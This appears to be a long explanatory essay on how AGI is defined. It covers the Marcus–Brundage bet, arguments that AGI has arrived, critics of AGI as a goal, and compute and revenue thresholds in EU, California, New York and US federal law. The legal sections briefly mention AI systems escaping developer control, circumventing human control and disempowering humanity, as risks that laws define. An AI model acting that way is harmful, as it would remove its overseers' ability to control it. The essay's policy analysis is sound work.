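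Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that other weights "could be reasonable". They also note that a system could score 90 per cent overall but be unable to form lasting memories, and they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. Aguilera Briones credits them with borrowing a theory they cannot rewrite to suit themselves, but notes that they still chose the weights, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining scores.

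### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Miles Brundage chose their test together, although they expected different results. They announced it as a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn a new video game within hours |
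| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Requiring success at eight tasks sets a high bar. A machine with the combined abilities of an ordinary adult, a lawyer and a programmer would succeed at only six, so it would also need two of the four hardest. Hardly any human could pass. Even if eight successes are strong evidence of generality, a machine with fewer could still have general intelligence.

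They tried to make the conditions fair. The successes can't come from ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to proofs that use mathematics already available in computer-checkable form, and required 20 successes out of 20. Judges whom both men accept will decide the result.

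The loser of the bet donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. At those odds Brundage would normally need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning to expect a gain. But both promised to donate their money whatever happens, so the bet mostly decides who picks the charities. Reputation is probably the larger stake for both. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

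On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. For the bet, however, the judges should consider whether a task is technically feasible, even if nobody has attempted it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence on the video game task, though that benchmark's games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

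Stronger evidence has since come from mathematics. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean verified it. A machine that can help write a checkable proof of that size can probably translate most published proofs too, although 20 out of 20 allows no failures.

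The discovery task is less clear. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. His objection follows the terms of the bet, which require a discovery "with little or no human involvement". Häggström described the same guidance as "judicious and patient prompting". The judges would have to decide how much prompting counts as involvement, and whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery.

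### The case that AGI is already here

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, declared that AGI had arrived. Their reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people confuse how general a system is with how good it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

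Agüera y Arcas attributes the difference to language. He argues that a model that learns to predict the next word in any text has to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, so language and reasoning are separate in humans. He answers that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models.

Agüera y Arcas and the sceptics are partly measuring different things. He counts the range of tasks that a system can attempt, while Hendrycks and colleagues count how many it does as well as an educated adult, and scored a model from the year of his essay at 27 per cent. Under Chollet's definition, the amount of text the model needed would also matter. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and so has an interest in AI's reputation, but his claim gives Google little advantage over its rivals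 because it applies to their early models too.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, made a similar case. It was written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the linguist Leon Bergen and the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin. They begin with the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and argue that today's systems would have satisfied him. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" machines with general intelligence exist, provided people make fair comparisons and avoid favouring humans. A fair comparison would presumably rule out tasks like the Oscar-calibre screenplay.

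These four have no obvious financial interest in the answer. Johnson, writing for the University of California, says that Nature invited their article and that it came out of a year of discussion between several disciplines. Their bold answer brought them attention, as it would have for most academics, but a firm "no" in the same journal might have attracted nearly as much.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accusing Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI and relying too heavily on benchmarks. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do so with photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same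 reliability ratings as people but, unlike people, tended not to become less confident when the evidence was thin.

The study identifies a real weakness, since a worker who never knows when to be unsure can do a lot of damage. Its historical argument is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as a later weakening of the idea, but Gubrud defined AGI in 1997 by its ability to replace people in industrial and military work. They also cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition as a statement of the original standard, but that definition is about behaviour too. It measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments, so a machine could meet it regardless of its internal workings.

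Some of their evidence is also dated. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and had solved open problems in mathematics mainly by searching and recombining known techniques. That reasonably summarized the isolated results available in early 2026, but it is much harder to defend after the proofs of that autumn.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects more to the question Chen and colleagues ask than to their answer. It points out that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. A reader can accept that a chatbot is intelligent in a broad, everyday sense without accepting that it is the AGI companies and governments have been preparing for.

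### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, or demanding a harder test each time a machine passes the last one. Sometimes that is fair, but a test can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. The clearest sign of this is a system that passes the test but plainly lacks the ability it was meant to measure. The sceptics' case is also stronger if they described the flaw before a machine they wanted to dismiss had passed. If their only objection to the test is that a machine passed it, the accusation is probably right.

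Turing's test had problems even before large language models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Nobody thought it was generally intelligent, so researchers had good reason to want a better test. A stricter version of Turing's test could still be useful, because a long conversation with an expert questioner is much harder to fake.

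ARC Prize had both theoretical and practical reasons to release new versions of ARC-AGI. Chollet's theory supported each new version, because heavy computation was hiding poor learning and because static puzzles cannot test exploration or planning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as part of real tasks too. But ARC Prize released the third version just as models were running out of room to improve on the second. A benchmark that every model passes stops attracting attention and money, so the foundation would have needed a new one even if the old one had measured the right thing.

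Forrester got the order of events wrong in accusing Marcus of moving the goalposts from the well-educated adult to the ten tasks. The bet came about ten months before the definition, and Marcus and Brundage drew its tasks from essays Marcus had published in 2023 and 2024. Marcus therefore did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. But in September 2026 he had both standards available, and he chose the harder one rather than asking how Astra would score on the ten abilities.

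Marcus also took some credit for Astra. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit internal models of the world, and when ARC Prize reported that Astra built them, he called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". His praise for the model therefore did not go much against his own interests.

Forrester set its own criteria for AGI in August 2025 and kept to them, but it set a very low bar. Its first stage of AGI needs only to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which most people would call narrow AI. In September 2026, Forrester announced that Astra had reached this stage and invited clients to book a session on what to do next. By Forrester's own account, Astra barely met two of the three criteria and was weakest on collaboration.

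Litt, who questioned the proof task, argued in March 2025 that people were exaggerating what AI would do. He later made his own bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He had conceded by August 2026.

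## Critics who reject AGI as a concept or a goal

Gary Marcus doubts that AGI has arrived, but he proposed ten tasks that could help show when it does. Other critics object to the term itself, or to making it a goal. Yann LeCun objects because he thinks no intelligence is general. Four other objections would apply even if he were wrong: that people who define AGI present value judgements as technical choices, that AGI is a poor goal for research, that reaching it would not be a turning point, and that talk of AGI mostly serves to raise money and influence policy.

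### Value judgements in technical language

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health and well-being. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. A doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body and also judges its condition to be good. Someone who defines AGI likewise has to decide which abilities are worth having.

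One such decision is whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. By that measure, a machine that filled the world with paperclips (an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom) could be extremely intelligent. If intelligence included judging goals, the same machine would look rather stupid. Researchers who accept the first definition will tend to build systems that carry out instructions without questioning them. Those who accept the second might build systems that can object, and whether people want such systems is not a technical question.

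Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" looks more neutral, because Morris and colleagues offered it as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that one scale may not suit all three purposes. A scale for assessing risk depends on which dangers matter most, and people disagree about that. Morris and colleagues borrowed the idea of levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. The designers of that scale had also presented it as a communication aid, but critics found that it promoted one vision of future transport, centred on technology and led by experts.

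Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a definition of AGI can reflect values, but they object to leaving the choice of values to the people who build AI. They want the people AI will affect to take part, for example through citizens' assemblies. They doubt that publishing the reasons for a definition is enough, and cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89 per cent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed countries. People without specialist knowledge can read how the panel made its choices but usually can't work out an alternative.

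The psychologists' hierarchy of abilities suggests a partial answer, because it shows that people can use the same scale without sharing values. But testers can choose which level of the hierarchy to report, and they would have no such choice with a single threshold for AGI. A citizens' assembly would allow wider participation, but it might find it harder to agree on a definition than two companies signing a contract.

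The progress of 2026 does not resolve this objection. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help achieve something mathematicians value very highly, but it does not establish how much that should count in a definition of general intelligence compared with forming lasting memories or looking after a child.

### A poor goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical case. It describes six "traps" and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse.

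| Trap | Problem |
|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use one word for different goals and believe they agree |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can clearly refute |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers treat political, social or ethical choices as purely technical |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives, not merit, decide which goals researchers adopt |
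| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions |
| Normalized Exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have little say in the goals |

Sara Hooker argued in 2021 that neural networks recovered in the 2010s largely because the available chips happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think research goals can win for similar reasons, which they call the Goal Lottery. Researchers chase the top score on a famous benchmark because it brings them money and reputation, even if the score is a poor guide to how a system will perform in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of Chollet's ARC puzzles. He meant them to encourage new approaches, but press attention helped turn them into another contest for the top score.

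The paper also cites the decades when most researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that follow hand-written rules. This history is a good argument for pursuing several goals at once. Doing so would also have protected AGI research in the 2000s, when most AI researchers considered it eccentric.

Generality Debt takes its name from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. A developer who calls a system general can avoid saying what it is for, how well it must work and who would suffer from its mistakes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data, and coping with problems that were not in the training data. A model could accept text, images and sound and still fail at any task unlike those it was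 trained on. Until developers say which kind of generality they want, nobody can test whether they have achieved it or ask whether it was worth pursuing.

The paper recommends setting more goals, making them more specific, and giving other disciplines and the public a larger role in choosing them. But a vague goal can still guide work. OpenAI has pursued AGI for years without a precise definition, and its models have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. That weakens the claim that the pursuit of AGI undermines good science. However, those problems were about as specific as research goals can be, which supports the recommendation for more specific goals.

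Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that better definitions might avoid some of the traps, but think the term now attracts too much hype for careful definitions to help. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already describes its mission in similar terms.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the pursuit of AGI to a drive from the East Coast to the Bay Area. The driver can head for "the Bay Area" for days, but near the end has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Similarly, "AGI" was a useful direction when every existing system was narrow, but it has become less useful as systems satisfy some definitions and not others.

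Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, makes the same point by comparing AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at only from far away. People once expected AI to advance smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, and to meet all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities turned out to be uneven, it may meet some definitions years before others. Toner now prefers to name specific events, such as AI doing all the work of AI research, or AI no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips. She was one of the directors who would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI under its 2019 contract with Microsoft.

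*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a January 2025 blog post, used the analogy of a trip to New York to make a stronger claim, that arguments over whether AGI has arrived are evidence that it is close. This is weak evidence, since people can also argue because their definitions have little in common. Irving's comparison doesn't settle how far away AGI is either. Someone who thinks, as Joscha Bach does, that today's machines learn in the wrong way may still find the vague term useful.

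### Not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could tell at once that the bomb worked, and it soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate effect.

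Their main reason is that people take a long time to adopt new technology. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described how factory owners first used electricity as a direct replacement for steam power, with little success. They took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. He expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI.

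He gave software as a current example. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. A 30-day project might include 10 days of coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 21 days, so the team is about 1.4 times as productive.

Narayanan and Kapoor think no kind of AGI definition predicts AI's effects. They argue that the Charter definition describes the state of the world as much as the machine, because no AI can outperform medical researchers unless society lets it experiment on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test, and those based on benchmarks reward developers for doing well on them. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable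 event".

That was not quite true when they wrote it in May 2025, because the AGI clause was still in force and a declaration by OpenAI's board could have changed Microsoft's rights. Their claim became much closer to the truth once the companies dropped the clause. Real interest rates barely moved when Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since electricity could not do research to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might learn to improve itself and cause a sudden break, but they note that a system could meet a definition of AGI without having that ability.

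Mathematics in 2026 is a harder case for these critics, because a proof does not require anyone to rebuild a factory. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann hypothesis proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within a week of its release. In July, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to great feats of scientific creativity, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas. That now looks too pessimistic, even though a mathematician guided Claude's work. But he had also predicted that AI would do best at tasks whose results can be verified, and Lean can verify a proof. The critics' argument about the wider economy largely holds, because a hospital cannot check a new drug that way, and clinical trials can still take 10 to 15 years.

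### Raising money and steering policy

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that keeping AGI vague benefits the leaders of AGI projects. Hype about an ordinary product usually ends when people find out whether it works. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it rests on a promise to transform civilisation at an uncertain date, which almost nobody can check. Belsunces Gonçalves lists four uncertainties about AGI itself (its meaning, uses, timing and economic value) and five about its consequences (for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics). Investors with different hopes can all support a vague project, and its leaders can change their plans without admitting failure. Warnings of catastrophe also help the leaders by presenting them as guardians of humanity and drawing attention away from present harms such as biased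 algorithms.

As evidence, he cites statements by industry leaders and the money they raised. In April 2025 OpenAI secured up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, although there was no agreement on what AGI meant. The vagueness did not put investors off, but it may not have attracted them either, because OpenAI also had popular products. Altman and others played down the term that summer, and OpenAI still announced a $110 billion funding round the following February. But several companies had begun to promise "superintelligence", which is just as vague.

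He also cites the reported $100 billion profit test. The test is good evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft tied the term "AGI" to money, but weak evidence of hype, because the companies kept it confidential.

The theory also explains too much, because if every possible statement about AGI counts as hype, no statement could show that the theory is wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves treats utopian promises and warnings of extinction as serving the same elite, and does the same with support for regulation and opposition to it. Yet the investor Marc Andreessen called preventable deaths from slower AI development "a form of murder", while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to shut development down, so they cannot both be steering policy in the same direction.

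The progress of 2026 weakens this objection more than the others. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI "is not technically feasible", which is hard to establish about something he also says has no clear definition. He wrote that deep hype often fails to deliver "tangible progress", but AI companies promised faster scientific discovery and have since delivered important proofs. His criticism still applies to their promises of cheap goods for everyone and much longer lives, which remain unfulfilled.

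"The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, examines the ideas behind AGI. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people gain power without being held accountable.

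In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. AGI does have some historical connection to intelligence testing, since Goertzel chose "general" partly because it recalled the *g* factor, and critics have long accused intelligence tests of racism and bias against disabled people. But an idea's origins do not show what its present supporters believe, and an engineer can work on AGI without accepting any of the seven philosophies. The first known use of "AGI" also fits poorly with the TESCREAL account and with Belsunces Gonçalves's, because Gubrud used the term to warn about war, not to promise utopia or attract investment.

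Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. Nobody can do that for a system that is supposed to work in any environment, so Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks and develop safety protocols for them. The testing problem matters more now that a model can operate almost any software on a computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that a system built for one task can make a major contribution to science, but researchers who built only such systems might miss results like the proofs of 2026.

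### The critics' own interests

These critics can also gain from their positions. The north-star paper recommends spreading computing resources more evenly and giving other disciplines more influence, and most of its sixteen authors work at universities or small organisations. Two work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models from many developers and would probably benefit from a less concentrated field. Two others work at Google, which owns DeepMind, so their criticism goes somewhat against their employer's interest.

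Belsunces Gonçalves is helping to establish "hype studies", a field that held its first conference at his university in September 2025 and that can use a new theory of hype. Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, whose page on *The TESCREAL Bundle* sarcastically calls the seven trillion dollars it says Altman put on AGI a "measly price". Truthdig, an online magazine, reports that Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating its series on eugenics in the twenty-first century. The series gave them a ready audience for a theory connecting AGI with eugenics, though Torres may have taken it on because of the same beliefs.

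Some people who disagree about AI's dangers agree in rejecting AGI as a milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many warnings of catastrophe confuse what AI can do with the power people choose to give it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is among the best-known people giving such warnings. Yet Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that he also doubts AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because a system can be weak in some ways and already dangerous in others. A wish to calm or alarm regulators therefore cannot explain why people reject AGI as a milestone. Bengio wants regulators to look at dangerous capabilities instead, while Narayanan and Kapoor want them to look at how society adopts AI.

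Torres, who once supported longtermism, has changed position most clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis. They published the bestselling book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, then compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. That September they renamed their newsletter after the essay, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) called "the most influential thing either of us had ever done." In July 2026 Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers, "We're not AI skeptics." He agreed that AGI was "already here" in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement.

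He presented this as a restatement of his earlier argument, and the two are consistent. But Watters (2026) writes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI normal is, at least rhetorically, very different from calling it snake oil. The new emphasis brought the two men a larger audience, and their newsletter has more than 75,000 readers, according to Narayanan's conference biography. AI also improved a great deal over the same period, so the timing doesn't show whether the new emphasis or the improvement in AI mattered more.

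Narayanan's recommendations also favour his own field. He leads a team that evaluates AI agents, and he suggested in his lecture that perhaps half of the papers at a major AI conference should be about evaluation. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. It will study how quickly people adopt AI and what slows its effects, and it would have much less to study if those bottlenecks did not matter.

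## Laws: what regulators define in place of AGI

Critics who reject AGI as a milestone have mostly got their way in law. The main binding laws on advanced AI, passed in the European Union, California and New York, neither define AGI nor attach any duty to it. They use measures that are easier to count, chiefly the computation used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trains it. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do appear in a US defence law that created a committee, and in several bills that are unlikely to pass.

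### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models". Its definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition is close to what Agüera y Arcas means by AGI, but it includes no comparison with people. A model that translates, summarises and answers questions passably could qualify even if most adults could do all three better.

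The EU has avoided the argument over AGI but still has a smaller one over the word "general", because the Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes how the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to fill the gap. The Commission looks for models that can generate language, images or video and whose training took at least 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. But it conceded that some models below that figure may count and some above it may not, depending on how general they are.

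Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the current text of *Article 51* (European Commission), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide to add a model trained with less computation. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) explains that the class should contain the most advanced models of the day, so its membership can change over time. This approach compares models with one another, so regulators don't have to choose which humans and which tasks to use as a standard.

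### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

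Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this without being generally intelligent, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

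New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definitions, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In the version legislators passed in June 2025, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that this version also covered some smaller models with similar capabilities if their computing cost more than $5 million, and that it defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The amended law replaces that spending test with a revenue test.

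The change matters most for a well-funded company with few customers. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under New York's first version, but not under the amended law or in California. California's legislators acknowledged part of the problem, writing that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

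The state's Department of Technology must review these terms every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The law requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A definition based on AGI does badly on all three criteria. One based on computation does well on the first two, but outsiders usually have to trust the company's figure or estimate their own.

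### Working out the computation

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can make a fair estimate of the computation used to train it. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens.

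Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only 36 per cent of California's threshold for frontier models. The model would therefore have stricter duties in the EU but no frontier-model duties in California. Tripling the training tokens would put it above California's threshold, and cutting them to a quarter would put it below the EU's.

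| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Three times as much text | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Better method needing a quarter of the text | 400 billion | 3.75 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
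| Only a tenth of the parameters active at a time | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The third model could be just as capable as the first, since its developer found a more efficient way to train it. The fourth uses a common design in which each token passes through only part of the network. It may be somewhat weaker than the first, but probably not ten times weaker.

A compute threshold can also miss a small model that learned from a large one's answers. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, but it does not mention the computation that went into the larger model. New York's original $5 million provision would have covered some of these small models. A compute threshold also leaves out computation used after training, although a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same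 trained model, so no training threshold could distinguish them.

The opposite error is to include systems that pose little risk. A developer who trains a model wastefully on poor data can pass 10^26 and still produce a mediocre model. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect such changes, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

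These errors are easier to tolerate than a dispute over AGI, because two engineers with the same training records should get nearly the same answer even if they disagree about what the model can do.

### Astra under these laws

OpenAI almost certainly passed both compute thresholds with Astra. If each of the 100,000 chips that Jensen Huang mentioned performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a fairly cautious assumption for recent hardware, they would pass 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. OpenAI's revenue was also far above $500 million, so it would have had the duties of a large frontier developer in California whether or not Greg Brockman had announced the "AGI era".

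No one has identified any legal effect of Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived, in the US or the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he told journalists the US government had examined the model and asked for no changes. But the government had no power to refuse approval. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance.

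That order uses yet another term, "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after a classified test of their skill at cyberattack and defence. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that developers would know little about where the threshold lies. Keeping it secret may make the test harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the decision.

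In Europe, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a month before the launch. It can demand access to a model if the company's documentation is inadequate or if its own scientific panel raises an alert, but it doesn't approve models before release. A claim of AGI might matter for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can still classify such a model by its capabilities. A company that had called the model AGI would find it awkward to argue that those capabilities were modest. Astra was above that threshold, so a claim of AGI would make no difference to its classification.

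### AGI in the US defence act

Congress used the term AGI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials. The committee is to forecast the development of AI, study what adversaries are doing and prepare policies for advanced systems, including any that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The term appears four times in the section, but Congress did not define it, although it did define "innovation ecosystem".

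An earlier Senate bill, introduced in July 2025, defined AGI. Its purpose was to establish an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025). ModernAction, a website that summarises bills, called the definition broad because it covered any system with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The word "potential" would have made the definition especially hard to apply, because people disagree about what existing models might do with better software or more training.

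Leaving AGI undefined did little harm here. The committee has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year, and no company's rights depend on whether committee members agree on what AGI means. But Congress assumed that AGI did not yet exist when it placed AGI among systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Anyone who thinks the first language models were AGI would reject that assumption.

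### Bills that define superintelligence

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control".

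The second characteristic is an ordinary definition of AGI. A system that only matched people at most tasks would meet it, although "superintelligence" usually means something far beyond human ability. The third is very loose, because a coding agent with access to its own software could "potentially" do many things. Two experts could disagree completely about what was plausible for the same agent.

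However, the senators attached no penalty to this definition. The bill's binding duties apply to the developer of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, who would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. Because the system doesn't have to be general, a very large weather model would also be covered. The definition directs the programme's research, which would be used to advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and how to respond, including possible nationalisation. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had joined its sponsors but that industry opposition might stop it.

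On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses much of the Hawley–Blumenthal wording but changes "most domains or tasks" to "a broad range" and leaves out long-term autonomy and self-modification. A system also counts as superintelligence if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

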